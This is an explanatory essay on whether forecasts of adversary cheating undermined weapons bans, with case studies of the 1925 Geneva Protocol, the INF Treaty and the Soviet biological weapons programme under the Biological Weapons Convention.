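# Did predicted cheating by adversaries doom past weapons bans?

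## The argument and how to test it

A weapons ban is an agreement among states not to use, make or keep a particular kind of weapon. Governments have negotiated bans on poison gas, biological weapons, blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines. Opponents have often objected that a ban is not worth having because the adversary will not comply, so it will bind only the states that keep their word. This is the non-compliance argument. Part of it is a forecast about how some state will behave, which can be checked against history. The rest is a judgement about how much harm the cheating would do.

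The strongest version of the argument also covers what happens after the cheating. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge (2026) argues that authoritarian states use treaties to hold back American programmes and ignore terms that become inconvenient, while democracies comply strictly. When evidence of cheating emerges, in her view, the democratic government that concluded the treaty plays it down, because it has staked its reputation on the treaty and does not want to tell voters that they are less safe than before. This gives the cheater more time.

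Dodge relies heavily on the case of Germany between the world wars. The Versailles Treaty, which restricted German arms after 1919, gave Britain and France almost unlimited access to German territory for several years, but the two governments did little when clear evidence of violations emerged. If that is the usual pattern, better inspectors won't solve the problem, because governments lack the will to act on what inspectors find. The interwar case is strong evidence, but much of Dodge's evidence comes from limits on the size and number of weapons, or from terms that victors imposed on a defeated country. A ban that every party accepts freely might fare differently.

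Others argue directly from a state's record. In U.S. *Senate Hearing 115-795*, one speaker counted significant problems with Russian compliance in three of four agreements and inferred that Vladimir Putin was unlikely to let treaties stand in his way. The speaker then raised the separate question of what to do about it.

### What a state agrees to, and when

After negotiators settle a treaty's text, a government's representative signs it, but for most arms treaties the signature does not yet bind the state. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, signing signals a willingness to continue toward joining and obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, after the government has had time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. In the United States, two thirds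 of the Senate must agree. A state that did not sign can usually accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification.

The treaty enters into force once enough states have consented, and sometimes only if particular states are among them. Each consenting state is then a state party, legally bound by the terms. Some treaties also permit reservations, which are declarations that exempt a state from a provision or change how the provision applies to it.

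A country can sign a treaty and go decades without ratifying it. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear test explosions, but the Senate rejected it. The United States has kept to its terms anyway, as Dodge complains.

Verification means checking whether parties keep a treaty, using methods such as inspections, declarations and satellites. It can be quite informal. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) notes that states sometimes rely on their own intelligence services. Verification also does not have to catch every violation. The American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that it is effective if it reveals any militarily significant breach early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit, a definition quoted in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Hafemeister's review of Soviet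 compliance. Secretary of State James Baker later added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations.

### Four predictions in one

"They won't comply" can mean four different things.

The adversary may never join the treaty (non-joining), in which case it breaks no promise by keeping the weapon. Other governments can foresee this before they commit themselves, and they can write the treaty to take effect only when the states that matter have ratified it.

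A party may instead commit a secret violation by keeping, making or using the weapon while denying it. Germany announced the battleship Bismarck's displacement as 35,000 tons, but it was 41,700. According to Dodge, the British began to grasp the scale of the deception only after they sank the ship and interrogated the survivors.

An open violation is a breach that others can plainly see. German rearmament became one after Hitler took office in 1933, when the government stopped hiding its preparations and instead tried to conceal how weak it still was. Because other states already know about an open violation, whether the ban holds depends on how they respond.

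Last, a party may leave by the procedure that the treaty provides. Withdrawal is lawful, and it gives the other parties some warning.

A single treaty can pass through more than one of these. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range. On-site inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the last of the missiles had gone (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). From 2013 onwards, the Obama administration raised concerns about a new Russian cruise missile. This achieved nothing because Russia "continued to deny that it had violated the treaty", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Russia had violated the treaty in secret, but it was the United States that ended it, by withdrawing lawfully in August 2019.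 Someone who predicted in 1987 that "the treaty will not last" would have been right without saying which state would end it or how.

### The second premise

Even if the forecast is correct and the adversary will cheat, the ban is a mistake only if the cheating leaves the complying state worse off than it would be with no ban at all. Without a ban, the adversary may have the weapon too, openly and in larger numbers. This is easy to overlook because people naturally compare a broken ban with one that everybody keeps.

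The Soviet record under the INF Treaty illustrates the difference. An American presidential report of 1993 listed six Soviet violations, including two missiles left at a base from which they should have been removed and a ten-day refusal to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory. More seriously, there were 72 undeclared missiles in Eastern Europe, and the American government concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith over them. Hafemeister compares this record with the 1,846 missiles that the Soviet Union destroyed, which could carry 3,154 warheads, while the United States removed 856 warheads. He had worked on the Senate staff that asked for the report and plainly thinks well of the treaty, but even a reader who takes the worst view of the 72 missiles has to weigh them against the 1,846 destroyed.

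The better sceptics do supply the second premise, arguing that the treaty does its damage by leading the honest side to neglect its defences. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who advised on the Soviet-American talks on strategic nuclear arms, dismissed much of the quarrel over Soviet violations as legal trivia. He cared about the condition of the American military after two decades of arms control. If sceptics like Wallop are right, the damage comes from the honest side's own conduct, which it can change.

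The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the general logic in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). Two states each choose to cooperate or defect, and the strongest pressure to defect comes from the harm a state would suffer if it cooperated while the other defected. States that can survive being cheated can risk trusting the other side, since they need not act on the first ambiguous sign of menace. Jervis also gives an example of how this analysis can go wrong. A British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan covered what would follow if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did. It left out the case in which neither built, which made building look better than it was.

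A little arithmetic shows how the two premises fit together. Count having no ban as zero. Let G be what a state gains if both sides hold back, L what it loses if it holds back and the adversary cheats, and p the chance that the adversary cheats. The ban is worth having when

(1 − p)G − pL > 0, that is, when p < G/(G + L).

If G = 4 and L = 6, the ban has a positive expected value as long as the chance of cheating is below 40 per cent. At 30 per cent the expected value is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1, and at 50 per cent it is −1.

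A state may have a hedge, meaning something it keeps in case the other side cheats, such as protective equipment, other weapons or a right to retaliate. If the hedge cuts L to 1, the threshold rises to 0.8. A government could then think cheating more likely than not and still be right to want the ban. But keeping a hedge usually has drawbacks. If this one leaves the state 0.5 worse off whether or not anybody cheats, the threshold falls to 0.7.

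The formula can also support the sceptic's view. For a weapon that could decide a war before the victim had time to react, L might be 396 against the same G of 4, and a one per cent chance of cheating would be enough to remove the case for a ban. If a state would lose nothing by going without the weapon, L is zero and the forecast does not matter.

All these numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out two large factors, detection and repeated dealings. Detection changes L. Suppose the victim loses 6 if cheating goes unnoticed but only 1 if it finds out in time to respond, as it does four times in five. The average loss is then 2, and the threshold is about 0.67.

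Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) starts from his later essay on the subject. Iklé reasoned that if the victim merely restores the military balance that existed before the treaty, the cheater gains if undetected and breaks even if caught. To deter cheating, the victim must be ready to go further and spend more on arms than it otherwise would have.

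Repeated dealings change p, because a state that cheats today risks losing what it would have gained from the agreement in later years. Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In each period, a covert arms programme succeeds with probability λ, and everyone then learns of it. If it fails, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. The chance of exposure per period is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ), or 0.55 if λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5. A deal holds if that chance, multiplied by what the cheater would forfeit, is at least as large as the cheater's expected gain from arming, after costs.

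They conclude, contrary to the usual form of the non-compliance argument, that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state could always let inspectors in. The obstacle, in their view, is that inspectors who can confirm the absence of a weapon may also learn how to attack the base they inspect. They say Iraq obstructed inspections before the 2003 war because it feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide.

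### Questions for each case

Five questions, put to each ban in turn, keep the forecast apart from the judgement about harm.

1. Who predicted what, about which state, and when? A warning that somebody will cheat is nearly worthless, since few agreements go without a single violation, as Scharre and Lamberth observe. The date matters because a critic who speaks after the evidence is out is no longer predicting.
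2. Did that state join? If it stayed out, a forecast of cheating has nothing to be right or wrong about, though a forecast of non-joining has come true.
3. Did it break the rule? Secret violations surface late or never, so "no known breach" is the most that some records can support. Iraq is a warning in the other direction, against treating evasive behaviour as proof.
4. Did the breach give it an advantage, or bring down the ban? The advantage has to be one that the state would not have had without a ban. A treaty can also outlive a serious breach by one of its parties.
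5. Did the prediction itself prevent or weaken a ban? Jervis points out that suspicion, once voiced, makes others more likely to expect defection and so to defect themselves.

Predicting that an adversary will cheat can also improve a ban, which makes such predictions hard to score. In a later book on arms control between adversaries, Vaynman finds that states that expected deception have sometimes signed anyway and insisted on intensive verification. If the adversary then complies, the people who gave the warning may deserve some of the credit, so it would be unfair to count them as simply wrong.

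The argument is hardest to test where it persuaded governments to drop a proposed ban, because the adversary then never made a promise it could keep or break. The adversary may well go on to build the weapon, which opponents of the ban may see as vindication, even though a state that would have complied has the same reason to build when there is no ban. In Jervis's account, each side would give up the power to defect if the others were under the same restraint, but will keep it if they are not.

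The treaties that exist are also not a random sample. Coe and Vaynman found that most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor without inspectors on the ground. Good compliance with those treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with bans on weapons they can build in secret.

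## Poison gas and the 1925 Geneva Protocol

Any country with a chemical industry can make poison gas in secret, and the early bans on it did not provide for inspectors. In 1899, at the first Hague peace conference, a group of mostly European states declared that they would not use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or deleterious gases. Germany ratified the declaration, but the United States refused to sign it.

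On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the Allied trenches. Because they had fired no projectiles, the German government could claim to have kept to the wording of the ban. The claim convinced almost no one, and the Allies soon used gas too. By the end of the war, 35 per cent of the shells that American artillery fired in France contained gas.

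Sceptics have cited the First World War ever since. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Spring, 1996), a brief that the conservative Heritage Foundation prepared for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, treats the war as proof that the Hague rules on poison had little effect. That claim is hard to dispute for this war.

### What the Protocol banned

After 1918 the League of Nations asked its military advisers whether it could do anything about gas. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) reports that the advisers, all serving officers, held that limits on peacetime production would not stop wartime use and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The French delegate René Viviani thought that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder than with guns because of the chemicals involved, many of which had ordinary commercial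 uses. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, wanted to target secrecy instead. He argued that if scientists published all their research on war gases, no country could expect to surprise another, and gas would hardly be worth using.

A first treaty prohibiting gas warfare failed because France disliked its rules on submarines, a reason unrelated to cheating. The United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan agreed to the treaty at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, and the US Senate approved it by 72 votes to none. But France would not ratify it, so it never took effect.

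Three years later, at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the American delegation proposed a ban on exporting gas. Weaker states objected that this would leave the weapon to countries able to make their own. The delegates instead agreed to ban the use of gas, extended the ban to bacteriological warfare at Poland's suggestion, and signed the protocol on 17 June 1925.

The Geneva Protocol, barely a page long, forbids the use of poison gas in war but lets states develop, make and stockpile it. Zanders describes it as a contract, because the parties agree to be bound "as between themselves". If one party uses gas, its victim may use gas in return. The Protocol does not protect colonies, insurgent groups or states that have not joined.

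Many governments attached reservations when they joined the Protocol. FAS's *Geneva Protocol* lists Britain, France and the Soviet Union among those that declared it would no longer bind them if their enemies, or their enemies' allies, broke it. NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, says a "sizeable fraction" of the parties reserved a right to retaliate, which turned the ban into a promise not to use gas first. Most have since withdrawn these reservations because later treaties forbid the weapons in all circumstances.

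A state that ratified the Protocol therefore gave up only the first use of gas. It could keep its masks, its laboratories and a stockpile for reprisals. For any country with a chemical industry, this made the loss from being cheated (L in the earlier formula) about as small as it can be under a weapons ban.

### The Senate debate of 1926

President Coolidge sent the Protocol to the Senate in January 1926. He seems to have expected easy approval, since the Senate had approved almost the same words in a 1922 treaty. That vote came seven weeks after the treaty was signed, but debate on the Protocol did not begin until December, and its opponents used the delay effectively.

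Opponents of ratification included the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, which feared for its existence in peacetime, and the American Chemical Society, which had at least 500 members who had served in the Service. The American Legion was also opposed, and *U.S. Ratification Failure* notes that many of the veterans against the treaty had experienced gas themselves. In *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson adds the National Association for Chemical Defense, a large lobby formed expressly to prevent ratification. Supporters had no comparable organisation.

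Brigadier General C. L'H. Ruggles made the fullest argument that countries would not comply, in an address that the Army's Chemical Warfare School (1925) printed in its magazine. He gave three reasons for doubting that any agreement could hold. First, earlier agreements had failed. Second, a country could secretly make large quantities of gas while leading a trusting adversary to believe it was safe. Third, many people believed that a nation "with its back to the wall" would use anything that might save it, regardless of its promises. He added that in a war between two equal powers, if only one had prepared for gas, it would certainly win.

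Ruggles concluded that every nation must prepare in peacetime to use gas as effectively as possible, in case its adversary broke the agreement. That risk is a good argument for preparing but a much weaker one against the Protocol, which allowed those preparations.

Senator James Wadsworth, who chaired the Committee on Military Affairs, stated the forecast most broadly, saying it was "against all human nature" to expect a nation to deny itself a weapon that would save it. The American Chemical Society told senators that "all history shows that any effective weapon available will be used". Opponents needed a further argument to turn this forecast into a case against ratification. The Chemical Warfare Service supplied one, arguing that nobody would fund preparations for a kind of warfare the country had renounced. Wallop made a similar complaint about arms control decades later.

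But much of the opposition did not depend on what an adversary would do. Meselson's account gives most space to the claim that gas was humane. Wadsworth called it the least cruel weapon of the last war. Lieutenant Colonel H. L. Gilchrist, an Army doctor, had reported that 2 per cent of the 72,552 American gas casualties died, against 24 per cent of those wounded by other weapons. Senator David Reed asked whether, in a war with some Central American country, it would not be more merciful to disable the enemy with gas than to blow them up. Reed wanted the United States to be free to use gas first, against an opponent who had none, so perfect compliance by every other country would not have changed his mind.

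General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France, wrote urging ratification. He warned that allowing gas in any form would open the way to poisoning whole populations. No senator argued for the Protocol as vigorously. Its supporters in the Senate mostly clarified the text and promised that the country would stay ready for gas warfare. The political scientist Frances Harbour judges that they were not prepared to counter the military arguments. When the administration saw that it could not win a two-thirds majority, it withdrew the Protocol from consideration without a vote. President Truman withdrew it from the Senate altogether in 1947 as obsolete, and the United States ratified it in January 1975.

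It is hard to say how much the argument that other countries would cheat contributed to the Protocol's defeat in the Senate. Opponents could have made the same argument in 1922, when the Senate approved the Washington text without a dissenting vote. The opponents' organisation, the long delay and Americans' growing distrust of anything connected with the League explain the reversal better.

Staying out of the Protocol also did little to prevent the neglect of American chemical readiness that opponents expected from a treaty. The Chemical Warfare Service's budget averaged about $1.2 million a year in the late 1920s and early 1930s and fell to $800,000 in 1934. According to the reference article *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*, the American military obtained no toxic agents between 1922 and 1937.

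### Ethiopia, China and Europe

Italy ratified the Protocol in 1928. In 1935 it invaded Ethiopia, which joined the Protocol that year, and Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on soldiers and civilians. Ethiopia protested to the League of Nations. The League had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy over the invasion, and it lifted them in 1936, after Italy had won. Italy's defence ministry did not admit the use of gas until 1996, though few outsiders had doubted it. Italy had used gas against another party to the Protocol and faced no additional penalty for it, as the sceptics had predicted.

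Japan used gas repeatedly in China from 1937. It had signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1970, so this was use by a country that had not joined the treaty rather than cheating by a member.

Then came the war that everyone had been worrying about. Britain, France and Germany exchanged undertakings in 1939 to observe the Protocol. Apart from a few isolated and disputed incidents, the main belligerents in Europe did not use gas on the battlefield against one another in nearly six years of fighting. (Germany murdered people with gas in its extermination camps on an enormous scale, a crime that neither the Protocol nor the forecasts of the 1920s had in view.)

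Germany's collapse in the spring of 1945 was an unusually severe test of Ruggles's third reason. The German state had thousands of tons of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything in the Allied stockpiles, and did not use it even when it was about to cease to exist. In 1940, however, Britain planned to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if the Germans landed. Facing invasion, it would have broken its promise by using gas first. The Germans never landed, so nobody can know whether Britain would have carried out the plan, but its existence suggests that Ruggles understood governments better than the final record implies.

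### Why they held back

Spring credits the restraint to deterrence, above all to President Roosevelt's threats to respond in kind. Those threats can't have been the main reason throughout the war, because his best-known general warning came in June 1943, when the war in Europe was nearly four years old. But the broader case for deterrence is strong. Britain and Germany each expected retaliation for any gas attack, and both had issued masks on a large scale. Hitler's advisers suspected, wrongly, that the Allies also had nerve agents. When Winston Churchill asked his chiefs of staff in July 1944 to consider gas attacks on German cities, they objected partly because Germany would retaliate.

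The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) that fear of retaliation alone could not explain why Britain and Germany refrained from using gas. They had also hoped to restrain the bombing of cities and submarine attacks on merchant ships, but both escalated even though each side knew the other could retaliate. Legal rules alone don't explain the difference either, because the rules on submarines were quite explicit and did not last. Legro attributed the difference to each military service's ideas about how to fight. Air forces that believed in bombing looked for reasons to bomb. The armies had no such attachment to gas, which slowed an advance and burdened the attacker's own troops, so they did not press to use it.

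Faith (2010) counts Peyton March, the American Army's chief of staff at the end of the First World War, among the most outspoken opponents of using gas again. By the 1940s, planners also had to decide what bombers should carry. Many thought explosives and jellied petrol did at least as much damage as gas, against which the enemy had masks and decontamination squads. Gas was easier to give up because these planners saw no great advantage in it.

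The Protocol may have held because it banned something generals did not want to do, which would weaken the case for crediting the treaty. Richard Price offers a partial reply in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). He argues that the long campaign against gas, from the Hague onwards, had marked it as a special kind of weapon whose use would be a grave political decision. An officer who doubted he would ever get permission to use gas had little reason to build a war plan around it. On this view, the ban helped produce the indifference and poor preparation that other writers treat as rival explanations.

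The war in the Pacific provides some of Price's best evidence. By 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate against American forces with gas. American planners considered using it against the dug-in defenders of Japanese-held islands, where it might have saved many American lives. Neither country was a party to the Protocol, but the United States still didn't use gas. Roosevelt detested the weapon and had told Congress in 1937 that its use was inhumane. Fear of a reprisal against Chinese civilians may have played a part, so the case doesn't rule out deterrence, but deterrence is a weaker explanation here than in Europe.

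A single cause probably does not explain why so many governments held back for six years. Fear of retaliation seems necessary to explain why Germany and Britain did not risk using gas even at their worst moments. Legro's account explains why there were so few moments when either might have used it, since hardly anyone in their armed forces was asking for gas. The Protocol's contribution is the least certain. At a minimum, it gave the governments of 1939 an existing rule that they could promise each other to follow, and it made clear that whoever used gas first would be at fault.

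### Iraq in the 1980s

Iraq and Iran had both joined the Protocol by the time Iraq invaded in 1980. From about 1983 Iraq used mustard gas, and then tabun, against Iranian troops. Specialists sent by the UN Secretary-General confirmed the use of both in March 1984. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but did not name Iraq as the user until 1986, and never imposed sanctions over the attacks. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand people.

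Spring reports that a Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum delivered thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, to Iraq in the 1980s, and that Britain reportedly sold Iraq the same chemical in 1988 and 1989.

Nine years after Halabja, the US Senate debated joining a new convention that would ban possessing chemical weapons as well as using them. Opponents pointed to the weakness of earlier bans. Senator John Kerry replied that the failure to punish Saddam Hussein was one "of international political will, not of the treaty itself" (Congressional Record, 1997). He held many of his fellow senators partly responsible, and compared the Protocol to a domestic law, which is of little use unless somebody enforces it.

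Kerry's diagnosis fits the facts. Four years before Halabja, the UN had established that Iraq was using poison gas, so more inspectors would not have helped. The major powers did not want to penalise Iraq while it was fighting revolutionary Iran, and it is hard to imagine a treaty clause that would have changed that.

But the sceptics can accept all of this. Iraq supports Iklé and Dodge better than most of the cases Dodge herself relies on. If a treaty depends on political will, and governments tend to lack that will when the violator is a useful partner, a critic can fairly count that against the treaty.

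A critic of the Protocol still has to show that Iran would have been better off without it, which is doubtful. Once Iraq had used gas, the Protocol no longer stopped Iran from replying in kind, but Iran had no gas to use. It later acknowledged starting a chemical weapons programme during the war. Without the Protocol, Iraq could have used the same weapons with less embarrassment. Kerry also credits Iraq's violations with later spurring negotiators to finish the new convention.

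### Victims who could not reply

Set side by side, the main cases suggest that what mattered most was whether the target could answer with gas.

| Possible user and target | Did the Protocol apply between them? | Could the target reply in kind? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Yes | No | Gas used |
| Japan and China, 1937–45 | No | Hardly | Gas used |
| Germany and Britain, 1939–45 | Yes | Yes | Not used in battle |
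| United States and Japan, 1941–45 | No | Weakly by 1945 | Not used in battle |
| Iraq and Iran, 1980–88 | Yes | Not for most of the war | Gas used |
| Iraq and its own Kurds, 1987–88 | No, an internal conflict | No | Gas used |

In every case where a government used gas, the victim had little or no gas to retaliate with. Membership in the Protocol is a much poorer guide to who used gas, because two parties used it against other parties while two non-parties refrained. James Morrow, who has studied the laws of war across many conflicts, also finds that reciprocity explains much of states' compliance.

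The table leaves out wars in which nobody used gas, which are seldom discussed for that reason. The Soviet Union had gas when it attacked Finland in 1939, and the United States had it in Korea. Neither used it, although neither opponent could have retaliated much with its own gas. A defenceless victim therefore looks close to necessary for gas warfare but far from sufficient. Something else must explain the many times when a stronger side did not use gas, whether dislike of the weapon, fear of the opponent's allies or the norm against its use.

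For a country like Ethiopia, the forecast of cheating was correct and the ban gave no protection. The ban also required no sacrifice from Ethiopia, which had no gas to give up. The US senators who refused to ratify in 1926 represented a country with one of the largest chemical industries in the world, which made it as well placed as any state to withstand cheating.

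## Biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of germ weapons but, as with gas, left countries free to make them. By the late 1960s the US Army had spent 25 years doing so. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* lists anthrax, tularemia and botulinum toxin among the agents meant to kill, and brucellosis and Q fever among those meant to make troops too ill to fight. The Army kept munitions filled with these agents in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up germ weapons without asking any other country to do the same, and three months later he gave up toxins too.

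### Nixon's reasons

According to the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird had asked that spring for an immediate review of the chemical and biological programmes. The review was unfavourable to germ weapons. Living agents take days to make anyone ill, and sunlight or a change of wind can ruin an attack, so a commander could hardly plan on using them. They also added little to deterrence, since the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Meselson, the Harvard biologist, argued to officials that germ weapons are cheap, and that a country with a nuclear arsenal would gain little by perfecting a means of mass killing that poorer countries could then copy.

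The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep biological weapons as an option. Time's *Defense*, published the week after the announcement, reported that the Pentagon had called the weapons necessary to match the Soviet Union's. The Pentagon was right about Soviet capability, but it was arguing for parity, not yet predicting cheating, because in 1969 no treaty barred Moscow from making germ weapons.

### A treaty without inspectors

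Britain had already proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone, with United Nations investigations of suspected breaches. The Soviet Union at first wanted the same treaty to cover chemical weapons. It changed its mind in 1971, and the two superpowers presented a shared draft that August. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975.

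Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, make, stockpile or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They must also destroy any they already have. The legality of a tank of anthrax bacteria may therefore depend on whether its owner is making a vaccine or a bomb. The convention did not create an inspectorate. A state that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

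Iklé, who defended these terms to the Senate, had thought harder than most about cheating. In his 1974 testimony, *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, he conceded the treaty's "limited verifiability" and warned senators not to treat it as a precedent. He doubted that germ weapons had much military use, so the ban took away little that the United States would miss. If the Senate refused to ratify, he argued, the country would still have no germ weapons, and it would lose other countries' legal commitments not to make weapons "that we have already given up".

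That reasoning is sound for a country that has already disarmed. Insisting on inspections would probably have meant no treaty, since the Soviet government would not have let inspectors in.

### Who gave the warning

Almost nobody publicly predicted that the Soviet Union would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the Congressional Record, when the American and Soviet delegates agreed on a draft in August 1971, the chairman of the Senate's arms control subcommittee told colleagues that most senators surely shared his satisfaction. The Senate then held up the treaty for more than two years because of a dispute over whether the Geneva Protocol, which it was considering at the same time, covered the tear gas and herbicides that American forces had used in Vietnam. It approved the convention in December 1974 by 90 votes to none.

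Officials knew they could not check Soviet compliance and had little firm intelligence about Soviet germ weapons. Iklé's admission is about the closest thing in the public record to a prediction of secret violation, and he made it while urging approval of the treaty. Nixon signed the treaty but privately thought it meaningless. The warnings in 1926 about an earlier treaty were far stronger, but the main European powers largely kept it.

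### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. In 1973 and 1974, within about two years of signing the convention, its leaders set up an organisation named Biopreparat. Officially it made drugs and vaccines, but much of its work was on weapons, alongside the older laboratories of the Ministry of Defence.

Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, said the whole programme employed about 60,000 people, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, scientists bred antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and other bacteria. Virologists at Vektor, a Siberian centre, worked on smallpox and Marburg virus. Alibek said a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year in wartime. Many of the most alarming numbers come from Alibek, who made his living in America partly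 by telling this story, but the buildings and the accounts of other former employees support its outline.

The numbers also need careful reading because much of the programme was capacity for breakout, a rapid move to a usable weapon. Germs lose potency in storage, and the plan for some agents was to start production as war approached. But the convention bans developing the weapons as well as storing them, and Soviet scientists were developing them on an industrial scale.

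On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and the KGB collected the hospital records. Reports reached the West within months, and the United States raised the matter in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference. The Soviet government again blamed the meat, and several American scientists, including Meselson, found this explanation plausible.

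The case stayed open until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a secret network much larger than Western intelligence had imagined. Alibek defected in 1992. That April, President Boris Yeltsin banned offensive biological work in Russia by decree. The newspaper Izvestiya's headline on the decree, recorded in CBW Events' index of documents, *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*, ended "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived". In May, Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

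Meselson went to Sverdlovsk with a team that year, and they mapped where each victim had been on 2 April. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory. Farm animals had died farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Western governments did partly look away, as Dodge says democracies do. After Pasechnik's defection, George Bush and Margaret Thatcher raised the programme privately with Mikhail Gorbachev and avoided a public confrontation because they did not want to weaken him. But for most of this period, American officials lacked proof more than will. The Carter administration had asked about Sverdlovsk openly, and in January 1984 the Reagan administration formally told Congress that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention.

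### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating?

Alibek wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation and assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme better. They had some reason for suspicion. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's orders to destroy such stocks. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that double agents working for American intelligence fed Moscow false reports of a continuing secret programme. If he is right, the United States encouraged the suspicion that it was cheating, though it is not known how much weight Soviet leaders gave those reports.

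The timing suggests other motives too. In the early 1970s, prominent biologists led by Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences told the leadership that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible and that the Soviet Union had fallen behind in it. Military funding was a way to rebuild a science that Stalin's favourites had wrecked, which would have appealed to Ovchinnikov whatever the Americans were doing.

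In December 1991, Alibek and other Soviet officials toured Pine Bluff, Fort Detrick in Maryland and two other sites where they expected to find a hidden American programme, and they saw empty or converted buildings. Alibek says that the visit convinced him there was no such programme, but that his superiors still wanted a report describing one. His superiors seem to have used the belief as an excuse. Alibek and many other scientists probably held it sincerely, and it made their work easier to justify. Alibek believed it for so long partly because the convention did not provide for visits. Inspections would have reassured honest Soviet officials about the United States as well as exposing Soviet laboratories.

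### Yellow rain

The United States also made an accusation that later evidence has not supported. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the Soviet Union and its allies were using fungal poisons called trichothecenes in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had said that aircraft released a yellow substance that fell like rain, and that people then sickened and died. Haig's physical evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia on which a university laboratory had found the poisons.

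British government scientists found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had mixed pollen into the weapon to help the poison reach the lungs. But the pollen grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them. Meselson and Thomas Seeley, a specialist in bees, showed that the spots matched the droppings of wild Asian honeybees, which defecate in large swarms too high to see. In 1984 the two men stood under a shower of these droppings in Thailand. US Army chemists tested many more samples than the university laboratories had and found no trichothecenes. When an American government team interviewed refugees again, it could not confirm the most important accounts.

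Some analysts still think that attacks of some kind took place, and nobody can rule out every incident. The US government has never withdrawn the charge. But bee droppings explain the spots, and the laboratory evidence for a poison is very weak.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's 1980s booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* accuses Moscow, in one sentence, of maintaining an offensive germ programme and supplying toxins to its allies in Southeast Asia. It makes both charges with equal confidence, but the first was true and the second probably false. Matthew Meselson was right that the "yellow rain" cited as evidence of toxin attacks was bee droppings, though he had earlier too readily accepted the Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Better access to the sites would have helped to settle both cases.

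### Iraq and the rejected protocol

Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, when the Gulf War ceasefire terms required it to. Its germ programme of the 1980s was therefore mostly a case of a country staying outside the ban rather than cheating on it. By January 1991 Iraq had made thousands of litres of anthrax and botulinum toxin and loaded agents into about 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs. It did not use these weapons in the war.

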